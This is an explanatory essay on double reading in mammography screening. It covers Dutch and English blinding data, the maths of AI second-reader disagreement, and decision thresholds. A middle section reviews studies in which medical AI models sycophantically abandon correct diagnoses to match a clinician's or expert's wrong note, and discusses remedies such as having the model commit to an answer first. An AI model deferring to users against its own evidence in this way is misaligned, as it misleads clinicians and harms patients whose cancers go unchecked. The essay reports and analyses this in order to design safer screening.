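A screening programme in the south of the Netherlands switched between blinded and non-blinded reading every month from 2009 to 2011, so differences between centres can't explain any difference between the two sets of results. *Comparison of the diagnostic workup of women referred* (Weber, Klompenhouwer and colleagues, 2015) describes the programme. The Dutch figures in the table below are for 84,927 mammograms from this period, 43,184 of them read blinded, which *Arbitration of discrepant BI-RADS 0 recalls by a third reader* (Klompenhouwer, Weber and colleagues, 2015) analyses.

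| | England, blinded | England, not blinded | Netherlands, blinded | Netherlands, not blinded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readers disagreed | 3.6% | 3.4% | 1.9% | 0.8% |
| Women recalled | 4.0% | 4.2% | 3.4% | 2.8% |
| Positive predictive value | 22.1% | 20.6% | 22.3% | 23.2% |
| Cancers found per 1,000 | 8.8 | 8.6 | 7.5 | 6.6 |
| Sensitivity | 82% | 83% | 83% | 76% |

When the Dutch second reader knew the first answer, the disagreement rate fell by more than half. Agreed recalls, which rose from 1.4% to 2.0% of women, replaced about half of the lost disagreements, and agreed passes replaced the other half. Since the programme recalled anyone whom either radiologist flagged, deferring to the first reader changed the outcome only when the first reader had passed a woman whom the second would have recalled. This is probably why sensitivity was only 76% without blinding. Cooper and colleagues,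 summarising the Dutch results, report 2.1 interval cancers per 1,000 women without blinding and 1.5 with it.

The extra sensitivity came with more recalls and more benign biopsies. In a slightly larger set of 87,487 mammograms from the same programme and period, blinded reading led to about 4.4 more recalls per 1,000 women and found 0.9 more cancers, or roughly one for every five extra recalls. The difference in cancers found could be due to chance, though the difference in sensitivity was too large for that. Benign biopsies guided by ultrasound, for example, rose from 1.4 to 2.6 per 1,000.

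Arbitration explains why blinding raised recalls in the Netherlands and seems to have lowered them in England. With arbitration, an extra disagreement leads to another discussion, whereas under the Dutch rule it led to another clinic visit. The Dutch researchers later asked a third radiologist to settle the old disagreements as an exercise. With blinded reading, this would have cut the recall rate to 2.2% and sensitivity to 76%, which is the same sensitivity as non-blinded reading without arbitration, with about a fifth fewer recalls. However, the third radiologist knew that the decisions would not affect any patients, and might have been more careful in a real clinic.

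Second readers seem to defer more when the first reader is more senior. *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening* examined 83,265 sets of mammograms from Grampian, in north-east Scotland, where 11 readers worked in 81 pairings. The software initially hid the first reader's opinion, but the second reader could choose to see it. Agreement averaged 0.58 and ranged from 0.21 to 0.96 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. Pairs agreed more when the first reader had more years of experience than the second, and less when the second had more.

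If two people read independently, their agreement should be the same whichever of them reads first. But in Grampian, four of the ten readers whom the researchers could test agreed with the same partners to a different degree when they read second. The researchers could not tell who had looked at the first opinion, so they inferred deference from this pattern.

Pairs that agreed more did not find fewer cancers, but this is only slightly reassuring because the study could have detected only a very large effect. The 81 pairs found 712 cancers, about nine per pair, and their detection rates ranged from 0 to 31 per 1,000. The study also had no data on interval cancers, where much of the harm appeared in the Netherlands.

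Programmes have not agreed on whether to blind the second reader, partly for practical reasons. Before digital mammography, complete blinding was too complex, so Dutch second readers only tried not to see the first opinion, according to *Inter-observer variability in mammography screening*. Software has since made blinding easy. European guidance used to recommend blinding, but Cooper and colleagues note that a later version recommended it only for research studies.

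### AI that receives only the image

An AI second reader that receives only the mammogram can't defer to the first reader's decision. A programme that replaces an unblinded human second reader with such a system should therefore expect more disagreement, even if the AI is just as accurate.

This protection depends on the AI seeing an unmarked image. In *MC-CXR*, Lee, Kim and Choi (2026) tested ten vision-language models (AI systems that take both images and text) on chest X-rays with added arrows like those radiologists use to point out a finding. Eight of the models were general-purpose and two were built for medical images. An arrow pointing away from the abnormality changed 62% of the answers that the models had got right without it. Even an arrow pointing at the abnormality changed 42%. The new answers were scattered and did not consistently err in the direction the arrow suggested, and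 these models are not mammogram readers. But the result is a good reason to send the AI the original, unmarked image.

An image-only AI can still make the same mistakes as human readers, because it learns from images that people have labelled. If the label is a radiologist's opinion, the system learns to reproduce that opinion even when it is wrong. A biopsy result is a better label, but screening programmes mostly biopsy women because a human reader recalled them, so a tumour that both readers missed may be labelled as a healthy breast in the training data. Adding interval cancers and cancers found at the next screen corrects some of these labels, but only for tumours that somebody eventually found.

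Labels from routine reports can contain many errors. Lee and colleagues began with chest X-ray labels that software had extracted from radiologists' reports. A radiologist compared 240 of these labels with the images and overrode 26, or 10.8%. Some of the errors were probably the software's rather than the original radiologist's, but a system trained on such labels would learn from both kinds of error.

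Developers can also train a system to be good at what people are bad at. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier work by Wilder and colleagues on detecting breast cancer that has spread to the lymph nodes. They measured where pathologists performed poorly, then trained a model to be most effective there. If two systems have the same overall accuracy, the one that catches the first reader's misses would disagree more often and be a better checker than the one that repeats them.

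### AI that reads the clinician's opinion

Some newer systems, such as large language models, could read a patient's history, earlier reports and the first reader's notes, and a vision-language model could combine these with the scan. If the first reader's answer is in that input, the system can defer to it. Researchers use the term "sycophancy" for a model's tendency to agree with its user at the expense of accuracy, and they often attribute it to training that rewards answers people approve of.

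Experiments from 2025 and 2026 gave models a right or wrong clinical opinion before they answered, to measure how it affected their answers. None of the experiments used screening mammograms, and developers have since released newer models, so the exact rates matter less than the pattern.

Lee and colleagues ran the test closest to a second reader's work. They asked models to choose one of 12 findings on each of 240 chest X-rays, first from the image alone and then with a preliminary note that was either right or wrong. On average, models given a wrong note abandoned 78% of the answers they had got right from the image, and in 85% of those cases they switched to the finding in the note. A right note helped a great deal. GPT-5.5 scored 30% from the image alone, 71% with a right note and 11% with a wrong one.

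One weakness of the experiment is that the models were poor at reading the images. The ten models scored between 8% and 36% from the image alone, and guessing would give about 8%, so some of the correct answers that the notes overturned were lucky guesses. A better image reader would presumably have more reason to stick to its answer.

*Medical Context Distorts Decisions in Clinical Vision Language Models* (Restrepo, Ktena and colleagues, 2026) tested models on an easier task, classifying a chest X-ray as normal or abnormal with the help of clinical text. GPT-5 was right 83% of the time when the text belonged to the patient, but 18% of the time when the researchers substituted text from a patient with the opposite diagnosis. When they kept the original text and swapped the image instead, its accuracy was 82%.

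GPT-5 also scored 83% with the text and no image. A system that ignored the image would therefore score about 17% with the opposite patient's text, which is almost exactly what GPT-5 scored. GPT-5 could read the X-rays to some extent, since it scored 67% without text, but it made almost no use of that ability once the text supplied an answer. A second reader like this would nearly always agree with the first, so its agreement would be almost no evidence that the first was right.

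Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, tested 21 configurations of eight language models on written descriptions of 61 difficult published cases, asking each for a list of likely diagnoses. The prompts contained the case alone, the case plus an expert's list that included the right diagnosis, or the case plus a flawed list that omitted it. They told the models to do their own analysis and not to mimic the clinician. The expert's list raised the share of answers that included the right diagnosis by 20.4 percentage points on average, and the flawed list lowered it by 5.4.

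| Source | Models | Task | Correct opinion or text | Misleading opinion or text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | GPT-5.5 | Choose one of 12 findings on a chest X-ray | +40 points | −20 points |
| Restrepo and colleagues | GPT-5 | Classify a chest X-ray as normal or abnormal | +16 points | −49 points |
| Lopez and colleagues | Average of 21 configurations | Include the right diagnosis in a list | +20 points | −5 points |

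(Changes are relative to the same models' accuracy without the opinion or text.)

The flawed lists probably did less harm because they only left out the right diagnosis, whereas the wrong notes and the swapped text pointed to a wrong answer. The models in the written cases were also better at the task. *Beyond the Sycophancy Score* (2026) found that models tend to keep their answers when they can check a claim and defer to it when checking is difficult. A model that reads X-rays poorly can't use the image to check a note about it. If the same holds in screening, an AI checker would defer most on the subtle cases, where a programme most needs a second opinion.

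The models also varied widely around the average of 5.4 points. GPT-4o lost 29.8 points, while Gemini 3 Pro lost almost nothing. A programme couldn't assume that another model, or the next version of the same one, would be as resistant.

The same thing happened with real doctors in a trial by Everett and colleagues. They randomly assigned 70 US physicians to two groups, which worked through written cases with a specially instructed version of GPT-4. In the AI-first group, the system analysed the case before the doctor gave an opinion. In the AI-second group, the doctor answered first and then pasted the case and the answer into the system, which had been instructed to analyse the case independently.

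The researchers later compared the answers in 58 cases, 29 from each group. The AI's supposedly independent list included all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses in one AI-first case (3%) and 14 AI-second cases (48%). With so few cases, the exact percentages are uncertain, but a gap this wide is unlikely to be chance. Doctors in the AI-first group had seen the AI's list before answering, which should, if anything, have increased the overlap in that group.

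The order made little difference to the doctors' overall scores, which averaged 85% when the AI went first, 82% when it went second, and 75% without AI. The trial was too small to detect a difference of a few points between the two orders. On the final diagnosis and next steps alone, the AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher. But when the AI goes first, there is the opposite risk that the doctor will defer to it.

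### Committing to an answer first

One remedy is to ask the model for its answer before showing it the clinician's. Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026) show in *ROUNDS* that this works only if the first answer stands. They gave seven models the facts of 1,035 cases and asked for a diagnosis. They then presented a wrong diagnosis as the view of either experienced clinicians or medically untrained neighbours, and asked the model to reconsider without giving it any new medical facts.

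In every model, final accuracy was 4.6 to 38.2 points lower after the clinicians' advice than after the neighbours'. GPT-5-mini abandoned 159 correct diagnoses after advice from the clinicians and 20 after advice from the neighbours. In 116 of the 159 cases it gave a wrong diagnosis, usually the one the clinicians had suggested, and in the other 43 it declined to answer. Models built for medicine were no safer, and one of them, Med42-8B, gave up a correct diagnosis in 40% of all cases.

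The wording of the two kinds of advice differed, so Fang and colleagues repeated the test on GPT-5-mini and changed only the description of the source. Its accuracy was 64.9% when the advice was attributed to clinicians and 71.8% when it was attributed to neighbours. *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (2026) likewise found that models follow claims framed as an expert's more readily than a user's own opinion. The Grampian readers also agreed more with senior colleagues. This habit is sensible for someone who wants to be right on average, but it makes a checker worse at catching senior colleagues' mistakes.

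Other remedies leave the clinician's opinion in view and try to weaken its influence. Lopez and colleagues added a statement that the clinician was not confident in their reasoning. A flawed list had reduced how often GPT-5 without extended reasoning included the right diagnosis, from 75.5% to 65.1%. The statement closed this gap while keeping the benefit of an expert's list. They also ran each case 20 times and kept only the recommendations that appeared in more than half of the runs. Models had repeated 32% of the clinicians' potentially fatal suggestions in at least one run, but only 5% passed this filter. The filter also removed about a fifth of the helpful suggestions. In a small pilot by Lee and colleagues, GPT-5.5 switched less often when warned about possible conflicts between the text and the image.

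Letting the model reason at length before answering can also help. In *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers*, reasoning lowered sycophancy in most settings but made some previously unbiased answers sycophantic. A common weakness of such defences, according to *Benchmarking and Mitigating Sycophancy in Medical Vision Language Models* (2025), is that the model still has the misleading opinion in front of it as it reasons.

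Making a model more resistant to pressure can also make it worse at accepting corrections. Lopez and colleagues tested this by having a clinician argue with the model. GPT-4o gave way in 100% of cases when the clinician was right and 97% when the clinician was wrong. GPT-5 with extended reasoning gave way in about 6–7% of cases when the clinician was wrong, but in only 26–28% when the clinician was right. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) found a similar trade-off: removing a tiny set of weights that supported sycophancy also made the models less responsive to corrections from reliable sources.

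Stubbornness would be a serious fault in an assistant that a doctor relies on for a final answer, but it matters less in a second reader because an arbitrator settles the disagreement and nobody has to persuade the AI. A programme can therefore avoid the trade-off by withholding the first answer from the AI. *Beyond the Sycophancy Score* similarly recommends that, in ordinary use, people ask their question without attaching an answer.

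### The case for showing the first answer

There are still good reasons to let the checker see what the first reader decided. One is that the first reader may know that a scar explains an odd shadow, or that the woman has reported a lump. Lee and colleagues cite research showing that clinical history makes radiologists' reports more accurate and relevant, but that a wrong history can make them worse.

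But a programme can usually pass on the facts without the verdict. For example, it can tell the second reader that a woman had surgery on her left breast without saying that the first reader thought her mammogram looked benign. Restrepo and colleagues also gave models up to five irrelevant earlier reports, such as one on a knee X-ray. GPT-5's accuracy fell only from 86% to 84%, although some weaker models lost far more. The strongest models seem to be misled less by extra text than by text that supplies an answer. Facts and verdicts are hard to separate in earlier reports on the same breast, which contain useful history but also somebody's opinion.

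Training is another reason to let the second reader see the first answer. The Grampian researchers suggest that newly qualified readers could start as unblinded second readers and learn from experienced colleagues. They could learn much the same by recording their own answer before looking at the colleague's, which would also show them where they had gone wrong. None of these studies compared the two methods. The training argument doesn't apply to software that stays fixed while in use, because it doesn't learn from seeing the answer.

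The most practical argument for unblinding the second reader is that unblinded readers have fewer trivial disputes. In Grampian, a pair with a kappa of 0.8 sent 36 fewer cases per 1,000 to arbitration than a pair with a kappa of 0.4. That saves the arbitrator a lot of time, but not all of the difference comes from deference, because some pairs simply read cases alike.

The English figures suggest a much smaller saving. If deference explains the whole gap between 38.6% and 33.0%, it prevented about 2,200 disagreements among 736,701 women, or three per 1,000. In each case, the woman was normally recalled without arbitration. The Northern Irish and Bath meetings described earlier dismissed roughly half of their cases. At a similar rate, about 1,100 of the 2,200 women would have avoided the clinic if the readers had disagreed. In the Netherlands, where deference removed more than half of the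 disagreements, sensitivity fell by seven points, so some of those disagreements mattered for finding cancers.

The 20-point gain in accuracy from seeing an expert's list is a weak reason to show the AI the first answer. In those cases the expert already had the right diagnosis, so the AI's agreement added nothing for the patient. The AI could contribute a missing diagnosis only when the clinician's list omitted it, and in those cases seeing the list made it less accurate. Overall accuracy hides this because it includes correct diagnoses that the AI copied from the list.

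A programme can keep most of the benefits by having the checker record an answer before it sees the first reader's. Any disagreement between that answer and the first reader's should go to arbitration, even if the checker later changes its answer. Otherwise the checker can still defer at the last step, as Fang and colleagues' models did, and the programme would have no record of the disagreement.

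## What the right rate of disagreement depends on

A checker can add value only by disagreeing, because when it agrees with the first reader, the woman gets the result she would have had anyway. *The Value of AI Advice* (Wolczynski, Saar-Tsechansky and Wang, 2024) makes the same point, that AI advice can improve an expert's judgement only when it contradicts it. But a checker that disagrees more is not necessarily better, as three imaginary checkers show.

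### Three imaginary checkers

Suppose 100,000 women attend screening and 800 of them have cancer. The human first reader recalls 75% of the women with cancer and 4% of the healthy ones. The reader therefore misses 200 cancers and raises 3,968 false alarms, for a total of 4,168 mistakes.

If the second reader simply copies the first, it never disagrees and corrects none of these mistakes, just as the argument predicts.

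If the second reader flips a coin for each woman, it disagrees with the human on about 50,000 of them. Among the women the human passed, it flags 100 of the 200 with cancer, along with 47,616 who are healthy. One flag in every 477 is a cancer, the same proportion as among all the women the human passed, so the arbitrator learns nothing from a flag. *A Bayesian framework for estimating the incremental value of a diagnostic test* (Ling, Pai and colleagues, 2014) describes the general case: a test whose sensitivity and specificity add up to 1 is no better than a coin toss and adds no value to the test before it.

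A second reader that is never wrong disagrees with the human exactly as often as the human errs, which is in about 4.2% of women. Disagreeing more often would make it less accurate.

The premise that agreement changes nothing holds fairly well. Agreement from a competent checker makes a normal result more trustworthy, but the added trust helps only if the programme acts on it, for instance by inviting some women back later than others.

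Concluding from this that more disagreement is better requires two more assumptions. The first is that every disagreement is equally likely to be right, which is false of the coin. The second is that arbitration takes no resources and is never wrong. If that were true, even the coin would be useful, because the arbitrator would find its 100 cancers and dismiss everything else. But the best checker would then always contradict the human and send every woman to the arbitrator, which the programme could do without a checker.

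A more accurate second reader will often disagree less with the first. Kurvers, Herzog and colleagues (2019) prove this in *How to detect high-performing individuals and groups* for two readers whose errors are independent. If the first reader is right with probability p and the second with probability q, they agree with probability pq + (1 − p)(1 − q), which rises with q when p is above one half. Among 101 radiologists who had read sets from a pool of 155 mammograms, those who agreed more with their colleagues tended to be more accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.56.

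The relationship held for "kind" cases, which most readers get right, but not for "wicked" ones, which most get wrong. A programme pays for a second reader partly to catch wicked cases, so it can't simply pick the AI that agrees most with its radiologists.

Choosing the AI whose disagreement rate is closest to the perfect checker's 4.2% doesn't work either. Software that passed every woman would disagree only when the human recalled someone, which is 4.6% of the time, so it would have almost the same rate as the perfect checker but would never find a cancer.

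### Calculating the expected rate

A realistic AI might recall 80% of the women with cancer and 5% of the healthy ones. To work out how often it will disagree with the human, we can treat the two groups separately. Within either group, a is the human's probability of recalling a woman and b is the AI's. If their decisions are independent, the probability that only the human recalls her is a(1 − b), and the probability that only the AI does is b(1 − a).

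Usually the decisions are related, because some images look suspicious to almost any reader. The covariance, c, measures this. It is the share of women in the group whom both readers recall, minus the share ab that chance would produce. Each extra woman whom both recall leaves one fewer in the "human only" group and one fewer in the "AI only" group, so the rate of disagreement within the group is

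a(1 − b) + b(1 − a) − 2c

The overall disagreement rate is the average of the rates for diseased and healthy people, weighted by how common the disease is. Ling and colleagues give the probabilities of all four combinations of two test results, with separate covariances for the diseased and the healthy. The formula adds the probabilities of the two combinations in which the tests differ.

With c at zero in both groups, the 100,000 women divide up like this:

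| | Women with cancer | Healthy women |
|---|---|---|
| Both recall | 480 | 198 |
| Only the human recalls | 120 | 3,770 |
| Only the AI recalls | 160 | 4,762 |
| Neither recalls | 40 | 90,470 |

The AI and the human reader disagree about 280 women with cancer and about 8,531 healthy women, who together make up 8.8% of all women screened. The AI alone flags 4,922 women, of whom 160, or about one in 31, have cancer.

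Since 97% of the disagreements concern healthy women, the overall disagreement rate is a poor measure of how well the AI finds cancer. If the AI's sensitivity rose from 80% to 100%, the disagreement rate would fall only from 8.8% to 8.7%. If its false-positive rate fell from 5% to 3%, the disagreement rate would drop to 7.0%. Software that flagged 4.7% of women at random would also disagree with the human about 8.8% of the time, but its added flags would include about nine cancers instead of 160.

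The covariance also has a large effect. A covariance of only 0.01 among the healthy women removes 1,984 disagreements and lowers the overall disagreement rate to 6.8%. Half of those 1,984 become agreed passes, and the other half become agreed recalls of healthy women, whom most English units would send to the clinic without arbitration.

The two readers' recall rates limit how large or small the covariance can be. For this pair, the disagreement rate must lie between 1.0%, where their decisions overlap as much as possible, and 9.3%, where they overlap as little as possible.

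The disagreement rate also equals the two readers' error rates added together, minus twice the rate at which both are wrong (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026, *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*). A programme can use this to work out the minimum rate of AI errors or shared errors. If an AI disagrees with our human about 8.8% of women, and the human is wrong about 4.2%, the AI must be wrong about at least 4.6%. If it disagrees about 3%, both must be wrong about at least 1.2%.

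### How far the errors overlap

Human readers' decisions overlap a great deal, even when neither reader knows the other's answer. In Quinn and colleagues' English counts, both readers wanted to recall 2.4% of healthy women, compared with less than 0.2% expected by chance. This implies a covariance of about 0.022. The readers disagreed on about 3.4% of the healthy women, while independent readers with the same recall rates would have disagreed on nearly 8%.

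Readers also tend to miss the same cancers. The misses shared by blinded readers in Cooper and colleagues' study imply a covariance of roughly 0.13. Many of those tumours were probably impossible to see at the time, so an AI reading the same images would miss them too.

Overlap among healthy women and overlap among women with cancer have very different consequences:

| Covariance, healthy women | Covariance, women with cancer | All disagreements | Cancers among AI-only flags |
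|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 8.8% | 160 in 4,922 (1 in 31) |
| 0.01 | 0 | 6.8% | 160 in 3,930 (1 in 25) |
| 0.01 | 0.10 | 6.7% | 80 in 3,850 (1 in 48) |

Overlap among healthy women means fewer false flags for the arbitrator, but among women with cancer it halves the number of missed cancers the AI finds, while barely changing the overall disagreement rate. *Two-test algorithms for infectious disease diagnosis* makes the general point that when two tests depend positively on each other, the second is less sensitive among people who tested negative on the first. In the last row, the AI still finds 80% of all cancers, but only 40% of those the human missed.

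Some evidence suggests that humans and AI miss different cancers. *An Exploration of Discrepant Recalls Between AI and Human Readers*, a 2025 mammography study, looked at 26 cancers that one side caught and the other missed. The cancers the AI missed had a median size of 9 mm, compared with 21 mm for those the humans missed. This is encouraging, since a 21 mm tumour is well worth catching. But the researchers chose these cases because the two sides disagreed, so the study can't show how often both miss the same tumour.

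Evidence from forecasting and social science is less encouraging. In *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, Byun and Wilder (2026) found that the errors of people and large language models were positively correlated. Telling the models to focus on what others might have missed reduced the correlation but did not reliably remove it.

Byun and Wilder also prove that someone who doesn't know how good the AI is can still use it in a way that is certain to help on average, if its answers have at least some minimum relationship to the truth and its errors are unrelated or negatively related to the human's. If the errors are positively related, the guarantee requires a better AI or a worse human, in proportion to the overlap. For someone who knows how both sets of answers relate to the truth, any relevant information that the AI has and the human lacks is useful. A screening programme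 is better placed than most users to learn this relationship, because it can run the AI on old mammograms whose outcomes it knows.

People who ignore the overlap trust agreement too much. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) models a person who treats the AI's evidence as independent of their own when it isn't, and so counts the shared part twice. In our example, 71% of the women both readers recall have cancer if the errors are independent, but only 32% do with the covariances in the last row of the table. Someone who assumed independence here would be more than twice as confident as they should be.

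A programme might also consider using one AI to check another. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found that language models' mistakes became more alike as the models became more capable. If the same is true of image-reading systems, two excellent ones could miss the same cancers even though they rarely disagree.

### "Either" and "both"

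The simplest ways to combine two readers are to recall a woman if either flags her, or only if both do. Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues (2024), in *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests*, call these the OR and AND rules, also known as "believe the positive" and "believe the negative". Compared with one reader alone, the OR rule can't reduce the number of cancers found or the number of false alarms, and the AND rule can't increase either.

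Arbitration lies between the two. Suppose that women whom both readers recall go straight to the clinic, and that an arbitrator reviews the disagreements and recalls 80% of the women with cancer and 30% of the healthy women. The "overlapping" columns use covariances of 0.01 among healthy women and 0.10 among women with cancer.

| Rule | Cancers recalled, independent errors | False recalls, independent errors | Cancers recalled, overlapping errors | False recalls, overlapping errors |
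|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human alone | 600 | 3,968 | 600 | 3,968 |
| Either | 760 | 8,730 | 680 | 7,738 |
| Both | 480 | 198 | 560 | 1,190 |
| Arbitration | 704 | 2,758 | 656 | 3,155 |

With arbitration, the human and the AI together find more cancers than the human alone and recall fewer healthy women, even though the arbitrator is far from perfect. Overlap cuts the number of extra cancers found from 104 to 56.

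Guo and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 106 experiments in which combinations of people and AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. They prove that, under their assumptions, no rule for combining two readers' answers and confidence levels can beat the better reader if their errors overlap too much. This limit doesn't apply to an arbitrator who looks at the images again, because the second look adds new information.

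Simple voting among three or more readers can also work. In *Collective Intelligence Meets Medical Decision-Making*, Wolf, Krause and colleagues (2015) pooled radiologists' independent readings of mammograms by majority and similar rules. The pooled readings caught more cancers, with fewer false alarms, than single radiologists did. But *Combining independent decisions increases diagnostic accuracy of reading lumbosacral radiographs*, a study of spine imaging, cites earlier research on visual perception in which groups whose members differed widely in skill did worse than their best member. It notes similar results in the diagnosis of breast and skin cancer. So if an AI became much better than the radiologists, letting them outvote it would be a mistake.

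Assuming independence can make a second test look much better than it is. Fanshawe and colleagues examined a stool test for bowel cancer that 1,309 patients with symptoms took twice. The first test caught nine of the ten cancers, with a specificity of 90%. If the second test's errors had been independent of the first's, the "either" rule would have raised sensitivity to 99% and lowered specificity to 81%. The second test found no further cancers and added 48 false positives. Specificity fell only to 86%, because the two tests tended to be wrong about the same patients without cancer. Ten cancers are too few for a firm estimate of sensitivity, but the repeat test behaved more like the copying checker than like an independent one.

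### When a flag is worth raising

The programme can do better than choose a disagreement rate in advance. It can ask, for each woman the human has passed, whether sending her to arbitration is likely to do more good than harm. Let p be the chance that she has cancer, given both the AI's score and the human's "no". A flag always costs one review, R. If she has cancer, the arbitrator upholds the flag with probability u, and she gains the benefit of detection, B. If she is healthy, the arbitrator wrongly upholds it with probability v, and she bears the cost of a false recall, F. The flag is worth raising when

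p·u·B > R + (1 − p)·v·F

This is the same as requiring p to exceed (R + vF) ÷ (uB + vF).

For illustration, let a review cost 1 unit, a false recall 10, and let finding a cancer be worth 500. With the same arbitrator as before, u is 0.8 and v is 0.3. The AI should then flag any woman whose chance of cancer is above about 1.0%. Changing one term at a time gives these thresholds:

| Change | Flag if the chance of cancer exceeds |
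|---|---|
| None | 1.0% |
| A review costs twice as much (R = 2) | 1.2% |
| A false recall costs twice as much (F = 20) | 1.7% |
| Finding a cancer is worth half as much (B = 250) | 2.0% |
| The arbitrator upholds half as many correct flags (u = 0.4) | 2.0% |
| The arbitrator upholds half as many wrong flags (v = 0.15) | 0.6% |

Halving u has the same effect as halving B, because flagging a cancer doesn't help the woman if the arbitrator dismisses it. *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning* (2023), a paper on combining models, makes a related distinction. It calls disagreement within a voting group "good" when the majority is right and "bad" when the majority is wrong. Disagreement is bad in this sense when the AI correctly sees a tumour but the first reader and the arbitrator outvote it.

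With a perfect arbitrator, u would be 1, v would be 0 and the threshold would fall to R ÷ B, or 0.20%. The women whom the human passed have an average cancer risk of 0.21%, so reviewing all of them would only just be worthwhile, and so would reviewing those the coin flags.

B is the hardest value to settle. It has to average over aggressive cancers and those that would never have caused harm, so concern about overdiagnosis is a reason to lower B and flag fewer women.

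It is easy to confuse p, the chance of cancer in a woman the AI flags but the human has passed, with the chance in any woman the AI flags. In the example with independent errors, 11.4% of all the women the AI flags have cancer, but only 3.3% of those the human has passed do. With overlapping errors, the second figure is 2.1%. An AI's scores can therefore be accurate for screened women in general but much too high for the women only the AI flags.

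The threshold also applies to each flag, and an average can hide flags that aren't worth raising. Even if 3.3% of AI-only flags are cancers overall, the rate may be only 0.5% among a thousand low-scoring ones. The programme would do better to drop those, even though the flags as a whole are well worth reviewing.

Wolczynski and colleagues use a similar rule for an AI that advises an expert directly. Their system contradicts the expert only if the expected improvement, allowing for the chance that the expert will reject the advice, outweighs the burden of resolving the disagreement. In simulations, it added more value than advisers designed only to be accurate, and those advisers sometimes left the expert worse off than no advice would have. Their rule uses the chance that the expert accepts a given piece of advice, whereas u and v describe the arbitrator's responses to correct and wrong flags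 separately. The distinction matters because an arbitrator who upheld half of all flags, right or wrong, might seem receptive but would be little use.

### Opposing a recall

When the human wants to recall a woman and the AI doesn't, the possible gain is a false recall avoided, and the possible harm is a cancer sent home. Let q be her chance of cancer given the AI's score and the human's "yes". Opposing the recall is worthwhile when

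(1 − q)·(1 − v)·F > R + q·(1 − u)·B

With the same numbers, q must be below 5.6%. The human's "yes" has already raised the woman's risk a great deal, so this threshold is less permissive than it looks next to the 1.0% threshold for adding a recall. If the errors are independent, a recall by this human multiplies the odds of cancer by about 19, and a pass divides them by about four.

Given this, we can restate both thresholds in terms of the AI's estimate from the image, before it knows what the human decided. The AI should add a flag when its estimate is above 3.7% and oppose a recall when it is below 0.3%. In between, the programme should follow the human. If the AI and the human tend to make the same errors, the two thresholds would generally be closer together, because the human's opinion would add less to the AI's.

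An AI with only one operating point can't do this. Suppose it recommends recall whenever it estimates a woman's risk of cancer at above 2%. If its estimate is 1% and the human wants to recall her, it will oppose the recall, even though her chance of cancer given both opinions is about 16%. The programme can avoid this without showing the AI the human's decision, by keeping the two readings separate and applying a different threshold to the AI's score depending on what the human recorded.

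### Alarms and human monitors

Engineers studied much the same problem in cockpits, factories and power stations, where an automatic alarm and a person watch for the same faults. According to *Dual-Task Performance Consequences*, a study of collision warnings for pilots, Pollack and Madans first examined such teams in 1964. Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, then analysed them in detail using signal detection theory, which treats how well a detector can tell faults from noise separately from how readily it sounds the alarm.

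Sorkin and Woods modeled a person and an alarm that watch partly correlated noisy channels, where the alarm prompts the person to look more closely. Designers usually choose the setting that gives the alarm alone the best balance of detections and false alarms. Sorkin and Woods showed that this setting does not give the best performance for the person and the alarm together, and that large gains are possible if designers take the person's workload into account.

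In the screening example, an AI working alone, with nobody to arbitrate, should recall any woman whose risk is above 2.0%, because above that point the expected benefit of a recall outweighs its expected downsides. As a second reader, it should add a recall only when the risk is above 3.7% and oppose one only when the risk is below 0.3%. A manufacturer that tunes its software to perform best alone will therefore probably choose the wrong setting for a second reader.

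The flagging rule leaves out workload because it treats u as fixed. Suppose the AI has been raising 160 correct flags, and the programme lowers its operating point to add another 3,000 flags, of which 30 (1.0%) are cancers. At that rate, the extra flags are barely worth adding. But if the added work makes the arbitrator less careful, so u falls from 0.80 to 0.75, the lower value also applies to the original 160 cancers. The programme then gains about 14 cancers instead of 24, for the same number of reviews and false recalls, and the change is no longer worth making.

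### Why kappa misleads

Researchers often summarise agreement between readers with Cohen's kappa, as in the Grampian study. Kappa is the observed agreement minus the agreement expected by chance from the two readers' recall rates, divided by the largest value that difference could have had. *Clinicians are right not to like Cohen’s κ* notes that clinicians have long been unhappy with kappa because it can be low even when agreement is high.

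This is particularly likely in screening. Our human passes 95.4% of women and the AI passes 94.4%, so they would agree about 90.3% of the time by chance. They agree 91.2% of the time, so kappa is only 0.09. On a test set in which half the women had cancer, the same two readers, with the same sensitivity and specificity, would disagree far more often, on about 21.8% of women, but their kappa would be 0.55. *Effect of "Prevalence" on Kappa* similarly shows that, when the percentage of agreement is held constant, kappa falls as positive and negative cases become less balanced. A kappa from a test set with many cancers is therefore a poor guide to what will happen in a screening programme.

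Kappa also ranks the imaginary checkers badly:

| Second reader | Disagreement with the human | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Copies the human | 0% | 1.00 |
| Is never wrong | 4.2% | 0.21 |
| Passes everyone | 4.6% | 0.00 |
| AI, independent errors | 8.8% | 0.09 |
| AI, covariance of 0.01 among healthy women | 6.8% | 0.29 |
| Flips a coin | 50% | 0.00 |

The copier gets the highest possible kappa, and the perfect reader gets a lower kappa than an AI that makes thousands of mistakes. Grampian's human pairs averaged 0.58, so a programme that chose its AI by comparing kappas would reject the perfect reader as a poor match.

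Goel and colleagues discuss an alternative called error consistency, which calculates chance agreement from the two readers' accuracy instead of their recall rates. Two independent readers who are each right 90% of the time will both be right in about 81% of cases, so much of their agreement comes from accuracy alone. The error consistency score reflects how much the two readers' mistakes overlap. It is about 0.01 for the AI with independent errors and 0.23 for the AI with a covariance of 0.01 among healthy women.

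But this measure also depends mostly on the healthy women. Adding a covariance of 0.10 among the women with cancer triples the number of cancers that both readers miss, from 40 to 120, yet raises the score only from 0.23 to 0.25. A programme has to count the cancers separately to notice the 80 additional misses.

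## How often AI second readers disagree in practice

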